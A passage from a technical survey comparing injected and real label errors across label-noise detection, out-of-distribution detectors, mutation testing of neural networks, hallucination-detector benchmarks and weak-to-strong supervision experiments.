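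Lower in the ranking, the order was less reliable. Loss averaged over training ranked third with 20% symmetric noise and seventh with 50%, but fifteenth with 40% human errors. Averaging margins instead of losses makes little difference with symmetric flips but helps a good deal with human errors. Pickler and colleagues think this is because real mistakes usually involve a few similar classes, and the margin directly compares the label's score with that of the highest-scoring other class. Margins also had a clear advantage in their tests with flips to a single other class, which supports this explanation.

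No ranking method helps when the errors outnumber the correct labels. Most detectors did no better than chance on one class of the clothing photographs, in which 1,185 labels were wrong and 149 were right.

Pickler and colleagues also tested whether a few checked labels could make up for the difference between injected and human noise. Each method used the true labels of a small sample to choose which part of training to average over. With 1% of the training images checked, averaged loss missed 12.9% of the human errors in the 40% set, down from 17.1%. That was close to the 12.2% that the margin of averaged probabilities missed after the same tuning. Checking 10% of the images lowered the figure for averaged loss only to 12.7%.

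## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs when the training labels are wrong

A classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of animal and vehicle will give one of those ten answers for any picture, even one of a kettle. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that are unlike the training data, so that nobody relies on the classifier's answer for them. Most such detectors work from the classifier's outputs or internal features, so wrong training labels can harm them too. Researchers have tested the same detectors on classifiers trained with real label errors and on classifiers trained with injected errors at the same rate, which has not been done for TOWER.

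### Three ways to score an input

A neural network turns an image x into a list of features h(x), and the features into one logit z for each class. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) calls this the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max over k of exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses the logits differently:

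E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1, and a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the confidence. With T = 1, the logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a confidence of 98.7%, but the energies are about −10 and −5, so the second input looks less familiar.

The third score measures distance in feature space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature list to length one, u(x) = h(x)/|h(x)|, and finds the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image:

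D(x) = |u(x) − u(k-th nearest training image)|

This formula contains no labels, but the labels still matter because they shaped the features during training.

### Real and artificial errors at the same rate

*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tests 20 detectors on classifiers trained with six sets of real label errors. Five sets come from CIFAR-N, for which crowd workers relabelled CIFAR images, and have noise rates from 9% to 40%. The sixth comes from Clothing1M, a collection of photographs from shopping websites. A program labelled these from keywords in the surrounding text and got 38% wrong.

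For each real set, the researchers made two artificial ones with the same number of wrong labels. The supplement to *A noisy elephant in the room* gives the recipes:

- For uniform noise, another name for symmetric noise, flip that many labels at random.
- For class-dependent noise, copy the real set's transition matrix, as Wei and colleagues did. If 300 deer were labelled "horse", the program turns 300 random deer into horses.

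With the four clean label sets, that makes 22 versions of the training data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained each of three types of network three times on every version. They saved each network both at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training, which gave 396 classifiers. The unfamiliar images came from seven collections, including handwritten digits, satellite pictures and food.

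The matching makes this a direct test of injected noise as a stand-in, because the images, the networks and the number of wrong labels stay the same and only the placement of the errors changes. Comparing uniform with class-dependent noise shows how much it matters which classes people or programs confuse, and comparing class-dependent noise with the real errors shows how much it matters which images they mislabel.

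### How far detection fell

The median AUC across all the models fell by more than 5% even when 9% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. AUC measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar images from test images of familiar classes. The table gives it in percent, so 50 is chance, and each figure comes from the best of the 18 classifiers trained on the corresponding label set. GRAM, the last detector, checks whether correlations between features fall outside their usual range at any layer.

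| Dataset and detector | Clean labels | Real errors | Class-dependent | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (40% noise), softmax | 91.3 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 91.3 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 93.6 | 86.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, GRAM | 94.5 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
| Clothing1M (38% noise), softmax | 77.6 | 66.0 | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| Clothing1M, energy | 85.2 | 76.3 | 85.3 | 76.6 |
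| Clothing1M, nearest neighbours | 85.3 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 80.9 |
| Clothing1M, GRAM | 91.0 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 95.4 |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that most detectors perform better with real label errors than with artificial ones at the same rate, and that uniform noise is the hardest. On each of the five CIFAR label sets, between 15 and 18 of the 20 detectors had a higher best score with the workers' errors than with uniform noise. The proposed explanation is that a classifier can't learn which images or classes are likely to be mislabeled when the flips are random, so its confidence drops on all familiar images. When errors cluster in certain images or classes, its confidence can stay high on the rest.

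This is nearly the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found for accuracy, which the workers' errors reduced more than artificial errors did. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between noise types, but they pooled results from three kinds of network and two stopping points, which could hide a difference. Even if one type of noise does reduce a classifier's accuracy more, it doesn't necessarily make the detector worse.

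Clothing1M doesn't fit the general conclusion, because 15 of the 20 detectors scored higher there with each type of artificial noise than with the real errors. The supplement also reports the results as averages over the seven image collections instead of medians. In that version, 18 detectors still did better with class-dependent noise, but only 9 did with uniform noise.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend uniform noise as a worst-case test because it is easy to add to any dataset. This would have worked for most detectors on CIFAR. But on Clothing1M, the softmax score reached 73.9 with uniform noise and 66.0 with the real label errors, so a developer who took 73.9 as a lower limit would have been too optimistic.

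### Whether the ranking changed

The ranking of detectors changed with the noise type, but how much it changed at the top depends on whether results are summarized by medians or means. With medians, the best detector under uniform noise was also the best under real errors for only one of the six label sets. With means, it was the best for five of the six. Either way, every top detector used the network's internal features instead of its logits or probabilities.

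Further down the ranking, the changes were larger. Across the six label sets, the rank correlation between median scores under real errors and under uniform noise ranges from 0.48 to 0.87. Energy moved the furthest. On CIFAR-10 with 17% noise, it ranked second of 20 with the workers' errors and 18th with uniform noise. Using means instead of medians, it ranked third and 18th, so the change doesn't depend on which average is used.

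Choosing a detector by its score under uniform noise would still have worked fairly well. Under the real errors, the chosen detector's AUC would have been at most 3.6 points below the best available using medians, and at most 0.4 points below using means. Staying with the softmax score would have meant losing about four points or more on every label set, and over 24 on Clothing1M.

But the injected noise helped little with that choice. Choosing a detector by its scores on clean labels would have lowered the score by at most 3.4 points using medians and 0.5 using means. These scores also come from the best of 18 classifiers, picked by their results on the test images, so small differences between detectors may be luck.

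### Wrong answers that look like unfamiliar images

Label noise makes a classifier less accurate, and for many detectors the AUC falls along with accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that this link was strongest for the softmax score and generally weaker for detectors that use earlier layers. To explain it, they measured separately how well each detector distinguishes unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones and from misclassified familiar ones. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

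AUC = a · AUC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUC(misclassified)

Suppose a detector scores 93% on the first comparison and 50% on the second. Its overall AUC is 90.9% when accuracy is 95%, but falls to 82.3% when accuracy is 75%, even though its scores on the two comparisons haven't changed. The TOWER tuning had the same weakness.

For the softmax score, the median AUC for separating misclassified images from unfamiliar ones was about 50%, and it did not improve much with more accurate classifiers. Only four detectors had a median of 60% or more: GRAM, ViM (which combines energy with a feature-based measure) and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest class. The other 16 had medians of 55% or less.

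Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also ran a harder test with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection. They trained the networks further on half the species in a bird dataset, or half the aircraft types in an aircraft dataset, and tested whether the detectors flagged the other half. Uniform noise again pulled the AUC towards chance. These datasets had no matching set of real errors, so the test can't show whether uniform noise was a good stand-in for them.

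The detector's job determines whether confusing unfamiliar images with misclassified familiar ones is a fault. Someone who wants to find new bird species needs to tell an unfamiliar bird from a familiar one that the classifier got wrong. Someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers can reject both, a task that *TrustLoRA* (2025) calls failure detection. Twelve of the 20 detectors were consistently better at picking out misclassified familiar images than unfamiliar ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing classifiers on both problems together, because both occur in real use.

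Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores like confidence measure uncertainty, that distance scores measure how far away an input is in feature space, and that neither is the same as unfamiliarity. If they are right, feature-based detectors do have an advantage under label noise, but it has a limit that cleaner labels won't remove.

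### Later tests with human errors

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 test related questions, but none repeats the rate-matched comparison. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) comes closest. Al Azad and Ibrahim trained another type of network on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and with the workers' errors. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector let through when its cut-off accepted 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The detectors in the last two rows also use nearest neighbours, but with training methods meant to limit the damage from wrong labels.

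| Method | Clean | Uniform, 10% | Uniform, 30% | Uniform, 50% | Human, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 56.4 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 76.1 | 60.2 |
| Energy | 39.2 | 60.4 | 62.1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 21.1 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 49.7 | 32.5 |
| With an estimated transition matrix | 18.3 | 18.5 | 23.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| NOODLE | 14.4 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 27.3 | 27.9 |

For the first three methods, human errors at 40% did less harm than uniform noise at 30%, which supports the earlier finding that real errors harm detectors less than synthetic ones. Gaps of a few points mean little here, because nearest neighbours did worse with 17% human errors (35.5%) than with 40%. The paper also gives identical detailed Mahalanobis results for human labels with 9% and 40% errors, presumably because of a copying mistake, but the rows above don't have this problem.

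The fourth row shows that a remedy can look better with injected noise than with human errors. Estimating the transition matrix during training, so that the network can allow for the wrong labels, cut the share of missed images by more than a third at 30% and 50% uniform noise, but did worse than ordinary training with 40% human errors. A likely reason is that one matrix can't describe errors that depend on the image. The remedy did help on the four human label sets with less noise. NOODLE, Al Azad and Ibrahim's own method, adds a penalty that encourages the features to stay in compact groups, and it did best in every column.

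Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested seven training methods designed for noisy labels, using energy as the main detection score. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, six methods reached similar accuracy, between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their AUC for detecting very different images, such as digits and textures, ranged from 56.6% to 76.1%. Most of the misclassified images that the detector confused with unfamiliar ones had low-confidence predictions. With the DivideMix method, switching from clean to noisy labels lowered the AUC for separating misclassified from unfamiliar images from about 71% to 50%, even though the classifier made fewer mistakes.

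Mao and colleagues' results on real errors are mixed. A method called RRL had the highest accuracy and the best detection on food photographs labelled from the web. But on CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors, its AUC was 42.9%, which is worse than chance. RRL was the worst method and UNICON the best both in that test and with 50% symmetric noise, so testing with injected noise did identify the best and worst of these training methods. Most of the results come from single runs, and five of the six methods have the same AUC for two different sets of human labels, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

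Starting from features learned from other data may limit the damage from wrong labels. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers on CIFAR-100, first with clean labels and then with 40% human errors. One was an ordinary network trained in full, and the other was a single layer trained on top of CLIP's fixed features. On CIFAR-10 images, which look similar to the training images but belong to other classes, the ordinary network's AUC with the softmax score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, while the CLIP-based classifier's fell only from 79.9% to 74.6%. On photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training images, neither AUC changed by more than about half a point. A test that uses only very different images can therefore miss most of the harm from wrong labels.

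## Mutation testing, where label errors are planted to judge a test suite

Since the 1970s, software engineers have planted errors in programs to stand in for real ones. They check a program with a test suite, a set of automatic tests that each run part of the program and compare the result with the expected one. If every test passes, the program may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to find its faults. To learn how strong the tests are, engineers make copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and run the tests on them.

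Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of at least $50. A mutation operator, which is a rule for creating mutants, changes "at least 50" in the code to "more than 50". Only a test with an order of exactly $50 detects this mutant. If the suite has no such test, the engineer knows to add one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, excluding any that behave exactly like the original. TOWER, which came out of software testing research, used its noise-trained models in a similar way to judge a detector instead of a test suite.

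### Mutants and real faults in ordinary software

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. Engineers have usually relied on two assumptions to argue that they do. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes are small. The other, called the coupling effect, is that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complicated ones.

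Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this on 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the test suite with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants are a good substitute for the fault, the suite with that test should also detect more mutants. They used 230,000 mutants in total, and the suite with the test detected more of them for 73% of the faults.

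Part of that success comes from code coverage. A new test often runs lines that no earlier test reached, and it may detect mutants simply because it runs those lines. The mutation score rose in 209 of 222 comparisons (94%) where the new test reached new lines, but in only 153 of 258 (59%) where it didn't. Tests that reached no new lines detected an average of two extra mutants. Coverage complicates this result much as accuracy complicated TOWER's tuning.

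Just and colleagues also examined the 95 faults that had no matching mutants. Improved versions of existing operators could have imitated 25 of them, and new operators another 7. They found no suitable operator for the other 63, which were more than a sixth of all the faults. Mutants are therefore a useful substitute for most faults in these programs, but adding more of them won't cover the rest.

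### Planting faults in a neural network

A neural network's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code, so there are more places to plant a fault. *DeepMutation* (2018) introduced operators that alter the training data, the training program or the finished network. One operator, "label error", gives some training examples the wrong label. The test suite is the labelled test set. The paper tried the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but left comparing its faults with human ones to future work.

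Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, based their mutation operators on real faults instead. They went through three earlier studies of problems that developers had reported online or described in interviews, and left out faults that crash the program, since any test would reveal those. This gave them 35 operators, 24 of which they built into a tool.

DeepCrime's label operator replaces a chosen percentage of the labels in one class, by default the most common, with another, randomly selected label. The noise is therefore class-dependent, and with ten classes of equal size, a 30% setting changes only 3% of all labels.

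### When a planted fault counts as detected

In ordinary software, a mutant is detected if a test that passes on the original fails on the mutant. That rule doesn't work for neural networks, because training involves chance and two networks trained on identical data can give different answers. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies. The mutant counts as detected if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, is at least 0.5:

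d = (mean accuracy of the original − mean accuracy of the mutant) / standard deviation within each set

In an invented example, the original network averages 99.00% accuracy over 20 trainings, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. A mutant trained with some labels changed averages 98.90%, with the same spread. Its d is 1.0, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the mutant counts as detected. A second mutant averages 98.94%. Its d of 0.6 is large enough, but the p-value is about 0.07, so it goes undetected. With 40 trainings of each version and the same averages, the p-value would fall to about 0.01 and the second mutant would count as detected.

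The verdict therefore depends on the number of trainings and, for mutants near the threshold, on chance. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon (2022) compared this to a flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code, and proposed a decision rule based on Bayesian estimation.

To calculate a mutation score, DeepCrime looks for the mildest setting of each operator that the test set can detect and compares it with the mildest setting that the training set can detect. Humbatova and colleagues give the example of an operator that deletes up to 99% of the training data. If any deletion above 5% shows up in accuracy on the training set, but only deletions above 25% show up in accuracy on the test set, the score is (0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.05) = 0.79.

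For the label operator, they report the share of possible settings that the training set could detect. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the mildest detectable setting.

| Task | Settings detected | Mildest detectable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | about 3% |
| Recognising speakers | 97% | about 3% |
| Predicting film ratings | 94% | about 6% |
| Estimating gaze direction | 88% | about 12% |
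| Steering a simulated car | 81% | about 19% |

The last three tasks predict numbers instead of classes, so DeepCrime first sorts the numbers into three ranges and treats each range as a class. On MNIST, 3% of one class is about 200 of the 60,000 training labels. The threshold is probably this low in part because accuracy is measured on the training set. A network that memorised 200 wrong labels would lose a third of a percentage point of accuracy there, even if it classified new images as well as before.

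DeepCrime's mutants help distinguish a strong test set from a weak one. Humbatova and colleagues made a weak version of the MNIST test set by keeping only the 4,813 images that the network classified with complete confidence. The mutation score was 0.12 for the weak set and 1.00 for the full set. A rival tool that alters networks after training gave the two sets scores of 0.05 and 0.06. But a mutant can be sensitive to the quality of a test set without resembling any real fault. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 13,400 training runs for the experiments on five systems.

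### Whether a retrained network is still a mutant

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, object that the idea of a mutant doesn't carry over to networks trained on altered data. A mutant of an ordinary program differs from the original in one known place. Retraining a network after changing a few labels can change any of its weights, but so can retraining it on the same data from a different random starting point. This makes it unclear what counts as a "small" mutant. Mutation testing also relies on the assumption that programs are nearly correct, which is just as hard to apply to networks because developers don't expect them to get everything right.

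They also argue that the label operator mistakenly corrupts the tests instead of the program. In their view, the training labels are the tests, the network is the program, and the training procedure acts as the programmer, revising the network until it passes enough of the tests.

Humbatova and colleagues account for randomness in training by treating a network's output as a random variable and comparing 20 originals with 20 mutants. Both groups contain the ordinary variation between trainings, so the changed labels are the only systematic difference.

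This doesn't show the difference is small, but another of their measurements suggests it usually is. Averaged over the settings they tried, the label operator caused between 3% and 12% of training inputs to go from a right answer to a wrong one, depending on the task. A label mutant may therefore behave much like the original model even if every weight differs.

The argument about corrupted tests matters less when the aim is to judge a separate test set, because the operator leaves that set unchanged. Whether the planted faults are realistic is a harder question. Panichella and Liem think most data operators imitate mechanical processing errors, while the serious human mistakes, such as collecting a biased dataset, can't be seen in any single example.

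### Comparing planted and real faults in networks

Whether planted faults are realistic also matters outside mutation testing. For example, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses DeepCrime's mutants to evaluate tools that find and repair faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski measure this realism in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025). They collected 86 reproducible faults, 67 in training programs and 19 in training data, each with a corrected version. They then planted new faults in the corrected versions and checked whether the same test inputs revealed both the planted fault and the real one.

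They trained every version five times. For each test input t, they calculated m(t), the share of trainings in which the original network was right and the mutant wrong, and f(t), the same share for the real fault. Two measures compare these shares over all the inputs:

coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

overlap = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

Suppose there are four test inputs, with shares of 1.0, 0.6, 0 and 0 for the mutant and 1.0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 for the real fault. Taking the smaller share for each input gives a total of 1.2, and taking the larger gives 3.0. The mutant's shares add up to 1.6. Coupling is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so the inputs that reveal the mutant mostly reveal the fault too. Overlap is only 1.2/3.0 = 0.40, because the fault also affects two inputs that the mutant does not.

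Faults planted before training resembled the real ones more closely than faults planted in finished networks. They had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest median overlap for 64, counting ties in their favour. For most of DeepCrime's operators, median coupling was above 0.50, with the highest values around 0.60. Median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25.

Five trainings are too few for even a perfect substitute to score close to 1, so these overlaps are less poor than they look. If a mutant behaved exactly like the fault, and each affected input went wrong in half of all trainings, chance differences between the two sets of five would lower the expected overlap to about 0.6. If each went wrong in one training out of five, it would be about 0.36. The expected overlap also has a lower limit above zero, because borderline inputs sometimes go wrong after retraining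 alone. Ahmed and colleagues don't report either limit. They could estimate the upper one by comparing two separate sets of trainings with the same real fault.

### How real the real faults are

The program faults came from three public benchmarks, whose entries often differ from the faults that developers originally reported. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined 305 faults from five benchmarks, including these three. To pass, a fault's code, fix and training data had to match the original report, and the data had to be realistic. Only 47 faults (15%) passed, 42 of them among the 142 from the three benchmarks that Ahmed and colleagues used.

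One of these reports came from a programmer whose digit classifier was only 10% accurate, probably because the code rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's "fix" also changes the batch size and two activation functions, so a mutant that closely resembles this entry might be reproducing changes that the benchmark's creators introduced.

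The faults aren't all independent either. Of the 52 in one benchmark, 34 come from the same reports as faults in another, so the 86 faults provide less evidence than 86 independent ones would.

Jahangirova and colleagues also checked which faults DeepCrime could imitate by combining several operators. It could reproduce every part of 62 of the 305 faults (20%). Many of the others involve data of the wrong shape, for which DeepCrime has no operator. Without the two benchmarks whose faults it could hardly imitate, the share rises to 43%.

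### The missing comparison for wrong labels

Planted faults resembled data faults less closely than they resembled program faults. Overlap with the 19 data faults stayed below 0.4 for every kind of planted fault Ahmed and colleagues used. But these data faults were duplicates, outliers, missing values and inconsistent entries, and none was a labelling error.

Only one of the 86 faults involved wrong training labels. That fault, from a program for detecting attacks on computer networks, also included a wrong layer and a poorly chosen layer size. One class was so much more common than the other that the faulty, corrected and mutant networks all had the same accuracy, so the comparison was uninformative. The label operator's median overlap, somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25, therefore shows how well planted label errors imitate other problems, such as a badly chosen learning rate, rather than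 real label errors.

A follow-up study by Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, doesn't fill this gap. It used faults from the same four collections to choose settings for each operator, keeping a setting if at least a quarter of its mutants were above the median both for overlap with the real fault and for being hard to detect. For the label operator, it kept settings that changed up to 30% or from 50% to 90% of a class's labels, but dropped those in between. There is no obvious reason why changing 40% of the labels should be less realistic than changing 20% or 60%. Between 20% and 25% of all mutants were above both medians, which is close to the one-quarter cutoff, so small chance differences could decide which settings passed.

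CIFAR-10N could supply the missing real fault. An experimenter could train one set of networks on the workers' labels and another on labels with planted errors at the same noise rate, then measure how much the affected test images overlap. DeepCrime's operator changes the labels of only one class, so with ten equal classes it can alter at most 10% of them. That is just enough to match the 9% error rate of the workers' majority-vote labels.

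## Noisy supervision of language models and hallucination detectors

Mutation testing still lacks a comparison of planted and real label errors, but researchers have made one for hallucination detectors, which look for statements by a language model that have no basis in its sources. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark of questions that a model has to answer from a supplied document. An answer counts as unfaithful if the document contradicts any part of it or doesn't support it, even if the answer is true.

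### How clean the clean labels are

Three language models wrote the 3,224 answers in TRIVIA+. To find more hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept questions for which one of the models gave an answer that shared few words with the reference answer. About 35% of the answers are unfaithful.

A pool of 18 annotators labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or supplementary (text that makes no relevant claim). In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, and up to four more labelled it if those two disagreed. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least reliable annotators and collected three labels for each of the remaining sentences. A single contradicted or unmentioned sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. One answer gives the correct date and place of the Battle of Gettysburg but is unfaithful because it adds a casualty figure that isn't in the document.

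These labels are the most carefully made in the benchmark, but they probably contain many errors. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time. Under the strict rule, one wrong sentence label can also make the label for a long answer wrong. Dropping the weakest annotators must have helped, but the "clean" labels could still have an error rate not far below the 15% that Chen and colleagues later added on purpose.

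### Training on four kinds of noise

TRIVIA+ comes with four noisy label sets. An AI judge (a language model instructed to check each answer against the document) labeled one set. Two others restore the annotators' overruled labels, using the dissenting-worker and dissenting-label methods of Chong and colleagues. The fourth has some labels flipped at random. Chen and colleagues give the noise rate as 15% for all four sets, but they also report that the judge was only 74.9% accurate. That means about 25% of its labels are wrong, and only the other three sets have matching noise rates.

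They used these labels to train three detectors and tested them all on clean labels. One is Mistral-7B, a small language model, fine-tuned on the labelled answers. The other two use the AI judge, one with three labelled examples in its prompt and the other with a prompt that an automatic tool had improved.

| Training labels | Fine-tuned, F1 | Fine-tuned, accuracy | Three examples, F1 | Improved prompt, F1 |
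|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% | 0.692 | 0.670 |
| AI judge | 0.643 | 70.1% | – | – |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 69.8% | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 68.4% | 0.685 | 0.675 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% | 0.687 | 0.656 |

Random flips predicted the damage from realistic errors to the fine-tuned detector's F1, but not to its accuracy. They lowered F1 by about three points, much as the annotators' errors did. Accuracy fell by three to four points with the annotators' errors but rose slightly with random flips. According to the paper's introduction, realistic noise hinders detection significantly and random noise does not, but the results section reports no significant difference between them.

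The accuracy figures are the less reliable evidence. Chen and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximize F1 on the test set, so accuracy can change just because the cut-off moved. The largest gap, between random flips and dissenting labels, is 31 of the 645 test answers. Comparing AUC, which needs no cut-off, would show whether the detectors differ in how well they rank answers.

The scores of the two prompted detectors hardly changed, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how few labels they use. But the examples had little effect even with clean labels, since the judge scored 0.694 without any examples. The three examples were also cases the judge had got wrong, so mislabelled answers were more likely to be chosen. If a judge is 75% accurate and 15% of the labels are flipped at random, about a third of its apparent mistakes would be correct verdicts on mislabelled answers. The detector's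 stable score is therefore better evidence that the examples matter little than that the detector copes well with noise.

### When the test labels are wrong

Random flips were clearly misleading when Chen and colleagues put the noise in the test labels instead of the training labels. The table shows the measured accuracy of two detectors trained on clean labels.

| Test labels | Judge with three examples | Fine-tuned detector |
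|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| Random flips | 65.6% | 60.5% |
| Dissenting label | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Dissenting worker | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| AI judge | 93.0% | 68.5% |

Flipping 15% of the labels at random should lower a measured accuracy of 73.8% to 0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15 = 66.7%, close to the reported figure. Labels from the AI judge instead raised measured accuracy to 93.0%, because the detector uses the judge's own prompt with three examples added and so repeats most of the judge's mistakes. Anyone using random flips to estimate the effect of AI-generated test labels would expect the detector to look eight points worse than it is, but it looks 19 points better. Chong and colleagues found the same kind of inflation when a model had learned the crowd's mistakes.

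AI judges can be much more accurate than this. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But in 83 of its 87 mistakes, it marked a correct answer as incorrect. Random flips would have produced roughly equal numbers of each type of error on this nearly balanced set.

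*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) nevertheless uses random flips to predict the effect of an imperfect judge. Its detector performed almost as well with half its calibration labels flipped as with none, and the paper concludes that labels from a judge with 80–90% accuracy would do no harm. Randomly flipping half of a set of binary labels removes all their information, so this detector evidently makes little use of them. A few one-sided errors may therefore be harmless too, but the experiment didn't include any. It also left the test labels unchanged, although the AI judge's errors in TRIVIA+ were most misleading when they affected the test labels.

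### Hallucinations written to order

Experimenters can also put the error in the answer and leave the label unchanged. The older benchmark HaluEval does this by telling a model to write a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector had an AUC of 0.999 on HaluEval, but only 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+, whose hallucinations arose naturally.

The benchmarks differ in other ways, including document length, but HaluEval was no easier for a detector that hadn't trained on its planted errors. The AI judge without examples scored 0.815 on HaluEval and 0.825 on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned detector had probably learned to recognise the style of answers written to be wrong, which would not help it detect natural hallucinations. A test on HaluEval alone would not have revealed this problem.

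### Weak supervisors and their errors

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied noisy labels for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels. They measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that the student recovered:

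recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

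To test how much the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on features that a language model had extracted from science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly, and it did little better. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on these was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to a weak supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, having filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

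Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are long, and 200 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels are right for long and short questions alike, so the correct rule still fits best. If all 200 errors fall on the long questions, the rule "reverse the correct answer when the question is long" fits every label, and more data with the same pattern adds evidence for it. A student model can avoid learning this rule only if it can't detect length, stops training early, or has already learned enough about the subject to favour the right answers.

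Burns and colleagues tested almost exactly this case on full language models. They kept the supervisor's error rate fixed but changed which labels were wrong, flipping those of the longest questions, the shortest ones, random ones, or the ones on which a well-trained strong model was most or least confident. The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely. When the errors were on the longest questions, students quickly began to copy them. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. When they came from a real weak model, accuracy often improved at first and then fell.

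In the most extreme test, every prompt included the weak model's label, so the student could copy the labels without learning the task. The recovered share fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A training method that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers had recovered about 80% on the original tasks, but recovered only 4.6% here.

Larger students copied fewer of the weak model's errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warned that future models may be much better at imitating people than these students were at imitating smaller models. They considered random noise a poor stand-in for human supervision because it makes the problem too easy.

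### What later work added

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the idea into a formula for linear students. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they can't. For a student that keeps everything it can represent and discards the rest,

student's error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error,

where errors are average squared errors and A is what the student would get wrong even with correct labels. Suppose a supervisor's error of 5 consists of one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and A is 2. The student's error is 3 if it inherits only the smaller part and 6 if it inherits only the larger. The supervisor's accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't show which student will do better.

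Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't always identify the best supervisor. In one of their examples, two situations look identical without correct labels, but the best supervisor differs between them. A limited number of clean labels is enough to tell such cases apart. *Trust Functions* (2026) addresses a related problem by learning which of a weak model's labels to trust.

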